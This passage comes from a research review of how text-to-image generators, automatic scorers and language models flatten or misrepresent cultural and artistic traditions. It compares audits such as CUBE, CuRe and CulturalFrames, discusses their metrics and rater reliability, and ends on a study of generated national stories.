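| Bayramli and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL (2023); Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, FLUX.1 [dev] (2024) | 10 | None |
| Basu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022); Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 [dev] (2024) | 16 | None |
| Seo and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1 [schnell] (2024); HiDream-I1, Qwen-Image, NextStep-1 (2025) | 6 | 3 subjects of 36 |

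The newest of these generators came out in August 2025, so the scores are for systems more than a year older than the latest ones as of December 2026.

The audits contain less art than the art column suggests. CUBE's "art" includes traditional clothing, dance and other performance as well as styles of painting. CuRe's art artefacts are busts, frescoes, oil paintings, pottery and statues. These categories fit the art in European museums better than they fit papercutting or weaving, and embroidery is classed as fashion. CuRe has only 50 art artefacts across 64 countries, too few to compare one country's art with another's. *Exposing Blindspots* has three art subjects (dance, painting and sculpture) and pools their results with those for the other 33 subjects.

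All five audits also use countries as proxies for cultures. A prompt for "painting in China" can't show whether a generator treats Miao or Uyghur art differently from Han art. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that national labels hide minority communities.

### When the prompt names no country

The strongest evidence of a default comes from *Exposing Blindspots*. Seo and colleagues used a fixed template to write three prompts for each of 36 subjects, one with the word "traditional" (such as "Traditional painting in Kenya, photorealistic"), one with "modern", and one with neither. They ran these 108 prompts for each of China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, and also ran prompts that named no country.

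To compare the results, they computed a CLIP embedding for every image. For each generator they reduced the embeddings to the two dimensions in which they varied most and sorted the points into clusters. Each country then has a profile, which is the share of its images in each cluster. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two profiles *P* and *Q* are:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

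*H* is the Shannon entropy from the previous section. The divergence is 0 when the two profiles are identical and grows as they become less alike. Seo and colleagues converted it into a proximity score, where a higher score means the profiles are more alike, and averaged the score over the five generators.

The closest pair was images from prompts naming the United States and images from prompts naming no country, at 0.892 (95% confidence interval 0.844 to 0.931). In the printed examples, a chef, a farmer and a bridal couple look almost the same whether or not the prompt mentions the United States. The researchers also scored each image on a scale from traditional to modern. Images for the United States and for no country leaned modern in all five generators, while images for most other countries did not lean consistently either way.

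The five generators gave nearly the same result, even though Chinese companies developed three of them (HiDream-I1, Qwen-Image and NextStep-1). A developer's location therefore doesn't seem to explain the default. However, the prompt templates were in English, and a later section covers how much prompt language matters.

This is good evidence that the generators have a default and that it resembles what they draw for the United States. It is weaker evidence about art, because 12 of the 36 subjects are kinds of people, such as soldiers and students. A strong American default for those subjects could produce the overall result even if "a painting" drew on many traditions.

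Kannen and colleagues report a separate figure for art. They gave four generators prompts that named only a concept, such as "Image of traditional clothing", and made 400 images per concept in batches of eight. GPT-4-Turbo, a language model that can also read images, identified the country that each picture suggested. It then matched the picture to a known artefact with the help of an image search. The researchers calculated a Vendi score for each batch, counting two pictures as identical if they shared a continent, a country or an artefact, depending on the version of the score. The paper divides these scores by eight, so multiplying them by eight gives effective numbers:

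| Art, per batch of eight images | Continents | Countries | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Playground | 1.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Realistic Vision | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

Stable Diffusion XL's average of 1.1 continents means that most of its batches came from a single continent. The paper charts which countries dominated for dishes and monuments but not for art, so the continent is unknown. Human reviewers checked a small subset and found that pictures were matched to the right artefacts about 70% of the time, so small differences between generators are unreliable.

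The paper's headline diversity scores look much worse, at 0.07 to 0.13 out of 1 for countries in art, partly because they multiply diversity by an automatic rating of image quality, which averaged only 0.30 to 0.34 for art. A generator that drew eight pictures from eight different countries would still have scored about 0.3. The effective numbers are easier to interpret, and they support the conclusion that the outputs had a narrow geographical range.

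### How accurately generators draw what the prompt names

For fidelity, CUBE is again the most useful audit, because it scores art separately. Kannen and colleagues recruited raters in each of the eight countries, and three of them judged each image from their own country. They first decided whether the picture looked like something from their country. If it did, they rated how well it matched the named item, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (exactly). The average match scores were:

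| Country | Food, Imagen 2 | Landmarks, Imagen 2 | Art, Imagen 2 | Art, Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2.6 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| France | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| India | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| United States | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Brazil | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Japan | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Turkey | 2.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Nigeria | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

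Nigerian art scored lowest with Imagen 2 and tied with Japanese art for lowest with Stable Diffusion XL. Kannen and colleagues conclude that the generators do worse for the Global South, particularly Brazil, Turkey and Nigeria. The art scores broadly fit that pattern, but Indian art scored above American art with Imagen 2, and Japanese art scored poorly with both generators.

Nigerians judged only Nigerian images and Italians judged only Italian ones, so differences between countries could reflect how strict the raters were as well as how well the generator did. Agreement within the panels also varied widely. For this question, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.58 among the Indian raters, 0.21 among the Nigerians and 0.09 among the French.

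Comparing subjects within one country largely avoids the problem, because the same pool of raters judged them all. For Imagen 2, Italian art scored 1.6 points above Italian food, while Nigerian art scored 0.6 below Nigerian food. This is better evidence of a real difference in how the generator handled the two countries' art. The Nigerian pattern doesn't hold for every country in the Global South, since Brazilian art scored one point above Brazilian food. With Stable Diffusion XL, Nigerian art and food were almost level, at 2.0 and 2.1.

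These contrasts also show that results for food or buildings can't substitute for results about art. Nigeria ranked fourth of eight countries for food with Imagen 2 but last for art. Italy ranked fifth for landmarks but first for art.

Plain mistakes can also receive generous match scores. For "drag performance", one of the American art prompts, a generator drew a car race. Kannen and colleagues settled on a score of 2 instead of 1 because a drag race is a kind of performance.

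The CULTDIFF audit covers architecture, clothing and food rather than art, but it used a stronger design. Bayramli and colleagues recruited three raters from each country and showed them three real photographs beside each generated image. The raters judged how similar the image was to the photographs and how well it matched its description. With FLUX.1 [dev], the United States and the United Kingdom scored highest on matching the description in all three categories. The lowest scores in each category were 1.54 out of 5 for Ethiopian clothing, 1.55 for South Korean food and 2.28 for Azerbaijani architecture.

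The country rankings only partly fit the gap that Bayramli and colleagues report between overrepresented and underrepresented countries. China, classed as overrepresented, ranked last for overall similarity in all three categories for images from Stable Diffusion XL. Azerbaijan, classed as underrepresented, ranked first for architecture for images from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They classed the Asian countries as overrepresented by their place in the Asia Power Index, which ranks national influence and has no direct connection to how many images of a country appear in training data. They also recruited raters from five countries through college communities and the rest through Prolific, an online marketplace for survey participants, so some of the differences between countries may come from the raters.

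Of these audits, CuRe has the broadest coverage and the least favourable results. For each artefact, Rege and colleagues hired three people of the matching nationality and showed them an image generated from a prompt that gave only the artefact's name, such as "An image of jiaozi". The raters scored how likely the image was to show the named artefact, on a scale of 5. The average scores were 2.18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.25 for FLUX.1 [dev] and 2.53 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

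Two years of development had made only a small difference to cultural accuracy. Judging by their ratings on Image Arena, a site where visitors choose the better of two pictures, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 93% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because Image Arena's prompts are more detailed, but it suggests that much of what made newer generators popular did little for cultural accuracy.

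In CuRe, the largest gap between rich and poor countries on this question was 0.24 points, for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is small compared with the standard deviation of individual ratings, about 1.3. The generators were inaccurate nearly everywhere, and somewhat more so in the Global South. These averages cover all six of CuRe's subjects, so they don't show how large the gap is for art.

The raters' comments explain some of the noise. One rater gave a score of 1 for how well a generated version of the *Stanza dell'Amore Coniugale*, a work of sixteenth-century Italian art, represented Italy, because the clothes, composition and colours were wrong for the period. Another gave it 4 and objected only that the lovers were touching, which they don't do in the original. For the Hardangerbunad, a Norwegian folk costume, a generator drew a fjord. One rater noted that it was not a bunad but still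 gave it 5. Raters were scoring how likely the item in the image was to be found in their country, so a fjord could score highly for Norway.

*A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles*, mentioned in the first section, used a survey to compare named artistic styles directly and found that Art Nouveau fared best and naïve art worst. Naïve art, often the work of self-taught painters, tends to have flat perspective and uneven proportions. A generator that has learned to produce polished pictures might correct those features, but a ranking of styles can't show whether that happened.

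### Audits designed for photographs

Several of these audits treat a realistic photograph as the ideal output, which is a problem when the subject is art. Seo and colleagues put "photorealistic" at the end of every prompt, including those for painting. Given "Traditional painting in Nigeria, photorealistic", a generator could reasonably produce a photograph of someone painting, a photograph of a canvas, or a painting in a photorealistic style. Only the photograph of a canvas would reveal how well the generator can depict Nigerian painting.

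CUBE has a similar problem. Its prompts come with a negative prompt, a list of things for the generator to avoid, which includes "painting", "cartoon", "people", "man" and "woman". The prediction for this list replaces *u*, the prediction without a prompt, in the guidance formula from the first section, so each step pushes the picture away from what the list describes. The paper gives only this list for all its subjects. If Kannen and colleagues used it with the art prompts, they were asking for a style of painting while steering the generator away from paintings, and for a person in traditional dress while steering it away from people.

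Their realism question also suits food better than art. The top score went to images that looked "extremely real, like a photograph". American art from Imagen 2 averaged 1.3, the lowest of the eight countries, while Indian art averaged 3.4. American art still scored 3.3 for matching the prompt, so its low realism score doesn't show that the generator was worse at it. A faithful woodblock print should not look like a photograph of its subject, and an audit that rewards realism would penalise it.

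### Adding detail to the prompt

An inaccurate picture could mean that the generator has learned nothing about an artefact or that the name failed to trigger what it had learned. Rege and colleagues tried to separate these two causes by prompting with the name alone, the name with a category, the name with a country, and all three together.

Their main example is banku, a Ghanaian dish that they class as a dumpling. The name alone produced an image of a bank, and adding Ghana to the prompt produced an image of a man. Only the full prompt, which described banku as a type of dumpling from Ghana, produced food, and a Ghanaian rater thought it looked like a generic dumpling with no connection to Ghanaian cooking.

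In the last step, the researchers supplied the category, which helped the generator draw the right kind of thing, but it drew the category's common form. This is relevant to flattening because a user who asks for a little-known kind of papercut, and explains that it is a papercut, may likewise get a common one. The picture would score higher for recognisable subject matter but still lack whatever distinguishes the tradition.

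DALL-E 3, a 2023 system from OpenAI, gave mixed results on pottery. It drew ceramic diyas (Indian oil lamps) accurately without added detail in the prompt. Its pictures of a jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot, did not resemble pottery, even with a longer prompt. More detail did improve its pictures of an amphora by the ancient Greek painter Hermonax. Rege and colleagues conclude that adding information does not reliably fix poor images. Their examples support that, but a handful of pots is too few to show how much added detail improves images for the average art prompt.

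DALL-E 3 produced images for 78.5% of the art requests, compared with about 95% for architecture and 98% for food and fashion. Rege and colleagues attribute the refusals to the system's safety filters, which nude statues or artists' names may have triggered. An audit that averages only the images it receives will miss these refusals.

### Repeated editing

People who get an inaccurate picture often ask for changes, so Seo and colleagues also tested whether editing helps. They took images from one family of generators and gave each of five editing models the instruction "Change the image to represent" a certain era, subject and country. They then applied the same instruction to each result, for five rounds in total. The editors were Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 2024 and four models from 2025: FLUX.1 Kontext [dev], HiDream-E1.1, Qwen-Image-Edit and NextStep-1-Large-Edit.

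Raters from each country saw the starting image beside the first, third and fifth edits. They scored each one from 1 to 5 for image quality and for cultural representation, and the researchers averaged the two. This combined score fell sharply over the five rounds for most pairs of editor and country. CLIPScore, the CLIP similarity between image and prompt, stayed flat or rose slightly, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the edits were harmless or even useful.

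Seo and colleagues interpret the decline as an erosion of cultural fidelity. The combined score can't establish that alone, because half of it is image quality, and repeated editing can blur or distort a picture of any subject. An automatic measure also fell at each step, which gives their interpretation some further support. It generates yes-or-no questions from Wikipedia articles and has a second model answer them by looking at the image. But a badly distorted picture would also score poorly on this measure, so separate ratings for quality and culture would be more convincing.

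A second test started with a green mannequin on a white background. The editors added a local setting, text in the local script, food, clothing and traditional accessories, in that order. Image quality fell as the edits accumulated. The text was often gibberish, and the accessories had the lowest image quality. Since the order was always the same, the accessories may have scored badly because they were unfamiliar or because the four earlier edits had already damaged the picture.

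The third test is the most relevant to art. Seo and colleagues gave two image-editing models a photograph and the instruction "Transform this image into the Nigerian style", or the style of another country. The image remained a photograph when the target was the United States, but often became a drawing or painting for other countries. One model, Qwen-Image-Edit, often changed the colours or added symbols associated with the country but left the clothes, signs and buildings much as they were.

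A painted image is a fair response to a request that uses the word "style". The difference between countries is harder to justify, because the instruction was the same for all of them. These image editors seem to have treated other countries as artistic styles and the United States as ordinary reality. The researchers looked at examples but did not count how often this happened.

### Variety within one country

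Researchers have studied internal variety much less than accuracy. *GeoDiv* is the largest attempt to measure it, though it covers only everyday objects. For it, Basu and colleagues generated 250 images for each combination of object, country and generator. Language models wrote multiple-choice questions about each object, such as what a house is made of. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model then answered them for every image. In a check with 240 questions, its answers matched those of human annotators 86% of the time.

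For each question they calculated a Hill number of order 1 from the shares of the different answers, then rescaled it to run from 0 to 1:

diversity = (exp(H) − 1)/(A − 1)

*H* is the entropy of the answers and *A* is the number of possible answers. The score is 0 when the answer is the same for every image and 1 when all possible answers are equally common.

The images were often very uniform. In pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 99% of Egyptian houses were stone and 88% of British houses were brick. Across the generators, 77% of cars in Nigeria appeared with a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of cars in the United States appeared with a paved one. FLUX.1 [dev] produced affluent, well-kept scenes with little variety, and Basu and colleagues think this suggests a trade-off between polish and diversity.

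The score doesn't account for how common each feature is in the real world. Suppose the question about houses has five possible answers, and the 12% of British houses that are not brick are split equally among the other four. The score is then about 0.18, which looks bad, although many British houses really are brick. To score 1, the generator would have to draw equal numbers of houses in all five materials, which would be less accurate.

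The same formula would penalise artistic traditions for having conventions. Accurate pictures of the white and gold Kasavu saree would score close to 0 on a question about colour, and a generator could raise its score by adding red and green sarees. The formula would suit art only if someone also ran the same questions on a collection of real works.

Kannen and colleagues measured variety within each country's art, using prompts that named both the country and the concept. They removed images that didn't fit the country before calculating the score, which prevents the Vienna study's error of counting failed pictures as variety. Because they had no matching set of real works, the scores can rank Imagen 2's results for different countries but can't measure how much of any tradition's range was missing.

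They also found that greater accuracy did not come with greater variety. For art, the correlation between a country's faithfulness score and its variety was −0.25, which could easily arise by chance with only eight countries. The result still gives no reason to expect that a generator that improves at drawing one typical example of a tradition will also produce more of its range.

### Neighbouring countries and the direction of change

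In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo and colleagues also report that generators blur the distinctions between countries, even between culturally distinct neighbours. The images for the United States and those with no country specified were the closest pair, followed by China and Korea, at 0.888, and Kenya and Nigeria, at 0.864. India's images were often closest to those for the United States or those with no country specified, which Seo and colleagues describe as partial assimilation.

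The study does not compare its generated images with real photographs, which it would need to do to support its claim. Real pictures of China and Korea may also fall into similar clusters, since the two countries share building styles, crops and landscapes. The similarity between Kenya and Nigeria is more suspicious, because they lie on opposite sides of Africa and have very different art and dress. But their proximity of 0.864 would count as flattening only if real images of the two countries were further apart. The method may also exaggerate the similarity, because it reduces each embedding to two dimensions and may discard the details that distinguish, for example, a Yoruba carving from a Kamba one.

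Individual images suggest that the errors go in several directions. The failures that Seo and colleagues illustrate, from FLUX.1 [schnell] and HiDream-I1, include Chinese scenes with a Japanese look, the wrong traditional dress for Korea, and Nigerian scenes that resemble a safari. The Chinese scenes shift toward a better-known neighbour, like the dot painting that ChatGPT produced for the Ngunnawal. The Nigerian scenes are closer to caricature and seem to borrow a stereotype of East Africa. None of these errors shifts toward the American default, which appeared when the prompt named no country.

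The audits give good evidence that models have narrow defaults and are frequently inaccurate, but very little evidence about which styles the inaccurate images have shifted toward. Testing that for art would not require a large new set of images, because Seo and colleagues have released all of theirs, with the prompts and settings. Another researcher could add real paintings and sculptures from the six countries, along with works in the suspected majority styles, and calculate how far the generated images for each country have shifted toward those styles. The researcher would also need to rerun the painting prompts without the word "photorealistic".

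## Whether automatic scorers can judge minority art

Measuring that shift would require an encoder, and encoders learn from much the same kind of web images and captions as generators. If a tradition is rare in that data, the generator may draw it badly and the encoder may miss the mistake. Researchers also score pictures with vision-language models (language models that can read images), which have the same weakness. *HanMoVLM* (2026), a study of how well such models judge Chinese painting, blames Western-heavy training data for their "artistic blindness" toward non-Western work.

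An encoder trained on very few Polish cut-outs might place the Kurpie and Łowicz styles so close together that a generator could merge them without changing any score. An encoder might also give a high score to a cliché. If most captions containing "Aboriginal art" accompany dot paintings, CLIP could rate a dot painting as a good match for "Ngunnawal art", and the ABC's picture would have scored well.

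A poor scorer can also indicate flattening where there is none. If a classifier labels 40% of real Kurpie cut-outs as Łowicz, it would label about 40% of perfectly generated ones as Łowicz too, and an audit using it would report a serious loss of Kurpie style.

### What encoders recognise

*Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* found that CLIP tends to group artworks by subject even when their styles differ, probably because its training captions usually describe what a picture shows. CLIP could therefore place a Mughal miniature of a horse closer to a European painting of a horse than to a Mughal miniature of a garden.

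In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) needed a way to sort 30,000 generated images, so they compared seven encoders on broad categories of style. They tested the encoders on 1,600 labelled images from WikiArt, an online art collection. The results for three of the encoders are below. An F1 score of 1 means that a classifier found every image in a category and put no others there.

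| F1 score | CLIP | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 0.488 | 0.783 | 0.802 |
| Engraving | 0.539 | 0.788 | 0.850 |
| Illustration | 0.436 | 0.826 | 0.836 |
| Painting | 0.905 | 0.965 | 0.957 |
| Photography | 0.925 | 0.900 | 0.935 |
| Average | 0.658 | 0.852 | 0.876 |

CLIP nearly matched DINOv2 on photographs but did far worse on drawings, engravings and illustrations. However, DINOv2 and ResNet-50 had an advantage because De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić trained a simple classifier for them on 6,400 labelled examples, while CLIP had only phrases such as "an image of a painting" to match against each picture. Even ResNet-50, which dates from 2015, beat CLIP comfortably, so the labelled examples probably explain much of the gap.

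The low CLIP figures still matter because CLIPScore also matches images to words without labelled examples. If CLIP often fails to recognise an engraving, it is unlikely to recognise one region's engravings by name. These five categories are also much easier to tell apart than two neighbouring schools of papercutting. Labelled examples would probably help, but they are hardest to find for the rarest traditions.

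Using several encoders is a sensible precaution because they can score the same artwork differently. *Ethology of Latent Spaces* (2026) placed artworks on a scale from harmony to domination. Vermeer's *The Music Lesson* fell on the harmony side with two versions of CLIP but slightly on the domination side with SigLIP, a similar encoder from Google. Encoders that agree could still all be wrong, since their training data may share the same gaps.

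### Scores compared with human ratings

The best evidence on how scorers compare with people comes from *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025). Its 983 prompts describe family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals in ten countries. Four generators (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1 [dev], Imagen 3 and GPT-Image) produced 3,637 images, and three people from the relevant country rated each one. The dataset is not about art itself, so it bears on artistic traditions only indirectly.

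Raters scored each image 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched both what the prompt stated and what someone from the depicted culture would expect. A Hindu wedding, for example, should have a sacred fire even if the prompt doesn't mention one. Raters gave a 0 or 0.5 in 44% of cases, the headline figure. They objected to something stated in the prompt in 68% of those cases and to something unstated in 49%, with some overlap. Unstated expectations were therefore a problem in about 22% of all ratings.

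Nayak and colleagues compared these ratings with automatic scores using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two sets of scores rank the images in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The scorers that correlated best with people's ratings of how well images matched the prompt were UnifiedReward, a reward model, at 0.31, and VIEScore, which uses GPT-4o to produce a score and an explanation, at 0.30. CLIPScore did consistently worse. DeQA, a model trained to rate image quality, had almost no correlation with people's ratings of quality.

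Nayak and colleagues conclude that the scorers track human judgement poorly, but the human raters' correlation with one another was only 0.38, and the best scorers matched human ratings nearly as well as a typical person did. More importantly, averaging several people's ratings cancels out some of their individual quirks, while a scorer that gives clichés higher scores will do so on every image.

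VIEScore's explanations were less convincing than its scores. Four language models compared them with the raters' comments and gave them an average of 2.19 out of 5 for agreement. When the researchers gave GPT-4o their guidelines for human raters, the average rose only to 2.37, and the correlation for matching the prompt rose from 0.30 to 0.32. An audit that relies on such explanations could easily misdescribe what a generator got wrong, even when the score is about right.

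Training a model to judge images helps more. UnifiedReward reached a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the model it was built from, although its training did not focus on culture. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, trained a judge on pairs of *CulturalFrames* images. Its choice matched people's preference 83.5% of the time, compared with 76.8% for VQAScore, 72.5% for GPT-4o and 52.6% for CLIPScore. Guessing would give 50%.

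That result is encouraging, but the test favoured the new judge. Chang and Chen removed pairs with similar human scores, and the rival scorers had not been trained on this benchmark. Some pairs could also be judged without cultural knowledge. In one, the prompt asked for a priest in a German church, and the losing image had no recognisable church. The judge also relies on its underlying model for information about rare artefacts, so it could be much less accurate for a tradition that barely appears in that model's training data.

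### Vision-language models as art critics

A scorer must interpret art as well as describe it to catch a picture that looks right but lacks the original's symbolism, like Midjourney's versions of the *Arnolfini Portrait*. In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested this on real works from Chinese, Western, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian traditions. They asked 15 models to write critiques for 294 evaluation pairs, each made up of an artwork and an expert's critique of it. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each model's critique from 1 to 5 on five qualities by comparing it with the expert's.

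Across the 15 models, the average score was 4.1 for fluency and 4.0 for coverage of the expert's topics. Averages were lower for depth of interpretation (3.6), use of the tradition's own concepts (3.4) and factual accuracy (3.3). One critique of *Farewell at Jingjiang*, by the Ming dynasty painter Shen Zhou, called the brushwork "exquisite" but named no techniques.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models do worse at cultural interpretation than at visual description. The gap was wide for the weakest model, DeepSeek-VL2, which scored 3.50 for coverage and 2.64 for depth, but narrow for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 4.49 and 4.38. Gemini's accuracy was only 3.56, though, so a critique could score well for depth and still contain errors. The scores don't cleanly separate description from interpretation, because coverage includes symbolism, history and philosophy.

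Thirteen of the 15 models scored higher on critiques of Western works than on critiques of Chinese ones, and the average gap was 0.39 points. The models may have learned less about Chinese art, but the judge may also have given lower scores to equally good critiques of Chinese works, or those works may have been harder to write about.

Yu and colleagues tested two of these possibilities. When they compared only landscape paintings, the gap was 0.40, so the mix of genres doesn't explain it. They also hid the culture label from the judge for 50 critiques, and the gap grew from 0.54 to 0.61. This doesn't rule out bias in the judge, although they say it does, because the judge still had the critique and the expert's text, which would usually make the tradition obvious. A judge that was worse at interpreting Chinese art criticism would also mark it unevenly with or without a label.

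The scores also depend on which model is the judge. When Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 scored the same critiques, their agreement was −0.50, where 1 is perfect. The researchers chose Claude Opus 4.5 partly because it found a cultural gap in a consistent direction, which makes its scores weaker evidence that the gap exists. They later adjusted its scores to fit experts' ratings, but they used the same curve for every tradition, so the adjustment could not remove a bias against a particular tradition.

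The works themselves could explain some of the gap too. A critique of Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam* scored 4.95, and a model has far more writing to draw on about that fresco than about most paintings in any tradition. The researchers could find experts only for critiques in Chinese and English, and those experts may also have written more demanding critiques of Chinese art than of Western art.

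Human experts separately scored 99 critiques of Chinese works and 97 of Western works. If the judge showed a larger gap between the two traditions than the experts did on the same critiques, that would be evidence that the judge is biased. Until someone makes that comparison, a lower score for one tradition is weak evidence that models understand it less.

### Asking people instead

Experts can rate the work instead, but they disagree most about the qualities that are most important for judging minority art. In the study by Yu and colleagues, pairs of experts agreed at 0.54 on coverage and fluency but only 0.35 on depth, accuracy and cultural concepts. Experts are also scarce. The researchers stopped at 450 scored critiques because they ran out of annotator time, and a small tradition may have only a handful of qualified judges. A later section describes ratings by weavers.

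In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) argue that a single accuracy score is the wrong tool for much of this work. They borrow "thick" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who pointed out that describing a wink as a closing eyelid leaves out what the wink means. In their study, 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka wrote prompts about their own cultures. Each assessed the images alone, and they then discussed them in four-hour workshops.

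The participants judged the images in five ways. They looked for incorrect objects, such as a misshapen Lotus Tower, and for missing ones. They asked whether details were specific enough; one participant, for example, distinguished a Marathi sari from other kinds. They noticed things that didn't belong together, such as Chinese-looking lanterns at a Sinhalese new year celebration, and objected to unwelcome connotations, such as giving every Pakistani man a beard. An automatic scorer might detect a misshapen Lotus Tower, because the tower has one correct form, but connotations depend on the viewer and what they have seen before.

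Discussion also changed what participants knew. In Pakistan, they learned from one another that the festival of Nauroz takes quite different forms around the country, and one had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. A survey of people rating alone would have recorded their ignorance as a judgement about the picture. However, workshops are slow and their conclusions may not apply elsewhere, as Qadri and colleagues acknowledge.

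*Back to the Communities* tried to combine discussion with scores. Its researchers worked with 59 people from 19 countries. They had planned to build a benchmark, but participants warned them against a universal test of culture. In the resulting six-step method, evaluators describe their own background, agree on prompts, write down what they expect to see, generate several images for each prompt, score them separately and then discuss them together. The researchers tried the method with small groups from eight countries, using 312 images from Google's Gemini.

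Agreement within the groups varied widely. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.53 for the Pakistani group and −0.06 for the Nigerian one, which is slightly worse than chance. The Pakistani evaluators were all women in the same age range, and a more varied group might have agreed less. Some of the disagreement was informative. In the Swiss group, only the Swiss German evaluator noticed that a picture showed Bavarian lederhosen, while the French-speaking evaluators found the picture coherent, so a majority vote would have discarded the best-informed answer.

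The Swiss case also shows why nationality is a weak qualification for judging a tradition. *CulturalFrames* required most of its raters to have been born and raised in the country concerned and to still live there, which is stricter than many audits. But a person from Warsaw may know nothing about Kurpie papercutting. Even a skilled practitioner may lack the authority to speak for others or to discuss sacred designs. Participants in *Back to the Communities* worried that evaluation could become another way to extract a community's data, and one suggested that systems should decline to depict communities that don't want to be included.

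### Testing a scorer before using it

Large audits will still need automatic scorers, because people can't rate every image. Researchers can first test a scorer on works of known origin. The procedure proposed here draws on the studies above and uses three sets of test images.

For the first set, people who know the tradition choose real works from it, with the permission of the tradition's owners. The set should include recent and unusual pieces, such as the Mughal miniatures of women on bicycles, or the scorer may pass by recognising only the most famous examples. If the scorer gives these works lower marks than real works in a majority style, its marks for generated images will be unfair in the same way.

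This test should leave out any maker whose work helped set up the scorer. In *Style or Signature?*, Ashton (2026) tested an encoder on 320 paintings from four modern Western movements. Its embeddings identified the right movement 87% of the time, but only 77% when the comparison excluded other works by the same painter. For Surrealism, the figure fell from 71% to 51%. The encoder had partly been recognising painters, and a test that relied on a few prolific weavers could likewise credit a scorer with recognising a tradition when it was recognising individual weavers.

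The second set contains fakes. An artist could copy real Kurpie cut-outs and break one convention in each, for example by adding layers of coloured paper. Some fakes should be unusually polished and others crammed with famous motifs, to test whether the scorer gives clichés higher scores. The artist should also make copies with harmless changes, such as a bird in a different place, to check whether the scorer marks down any alteration. The researcher then counts how often the scorer rates the real work above its fake. With 100 pairs, guessing will usually give between 40 and 60 correct answers, so a result of 58 would not be good evidence that the scorer works.

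The third set contains real works from neighbouring traditions, with similar subjects so that the scorer can't rely on them. This set makes it possible to correct for the false alarms described at the start of the section. Let *f* be the share of real Kurpie works that a classifier labels as Łowicz, and *h* the share of real Łowicz works that it labels correctly. If it labels a share *o* of the generated "Kurpie" works as Łowicz, the estimated share that really are in the Łowicz style is

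x = (o − f) / (h − f)

With *f* = 0.4 and *h* = 0.9, an observed share of 0.4 gives an estimate of 0, which is right for the perfect generator. An observed share of 0.65 gives an estimate of 0.5. If *h* and *f* are nearly equal, the classifier can barely tell the traditions apart and the estimate is useless.

The formula assumes that every generated work belongs to one of the two styles and that the classifier makes the same errors on generated works as on real ones. Either assumption could be wrong, so knowledgeable people should also rate a random sample of the generated images. They should take the same three tests as the scorer, because a fake that fools them is not a fair test of a machine. The researcher should set the pass mark before scoring any generated work, and use only human ratings for traditions where the scorer fails.

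## Audits of generated stories and poems

Text is easier to separate into parts than an image. Researchers can delete every personal name from thousands of stories and examine what remains without using an encoder. This lets them check whether a model that writes about different countries changes the story or only the names and scenery. However, most audits of generated text use prompts for stories about nationalities, and few use prompts for work in a particular literary tradition.

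### One plot for 236 countries

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) sent GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story" 50 times in January 2025. They did the same for 235 other countries, for a total of 11,800 stories.

In most of the American stories, a woman leaves a stressful city life and returns to her small hometown, where people have lost touch with their history or a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town revives, and she stays. In the Norwegian stories, a girl called Freya or Astrid meets a forest spirit who warns that the village is out of balance with nature, and the girl usually rallies the villagers. A Ghanaian protagonist holds a festival and teaches everyone the traditional dances. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers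 into a refugee camp, and years of murals, vigils and storytelling lead to a peace agreement that lets them go home.

Rettberg and Wigers call this narrative standardisation. They point out that the best-known Norwegian folk tales have almost the opposite plot. The hero, Askeladden, leaves an oppressive family, outwits his opponents, wins a princess and half a kingdom, and never considers going back. But the prompt asked for a Norwegian story, not a folk tale, and a living Norwegian author might not write about Askeladden either.

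Hallmark's television films are a plausible American source for the shared plot, which closely resembles theirs but lacks their romance. Rettberg and Wigers cite a *New York Times* analysis of 424 of these films, in which 40% of the protagonists returned to the small town where they grew up. The resemblance can't show that the model learned the plot from the films, but later studies could test them as a specific majority style.

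The finding rests on Rettberg's reading of the stories rather than a count of plots. Rettberg closely read the American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories and sampled those from many other countries, where the same content kept recurring after about ten stories. The researchers tested only one small model with one odd prompt. They had added "potential" to the prompt because the model otherwise tended to summarise existing novels. When they later dropped the word, the model usually wrote in each country's own language. Since the word affected the language, it could also have affected the plots, and Rettberg and Wigers ask whether their prompt caused the similarity.

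### Removing the local words

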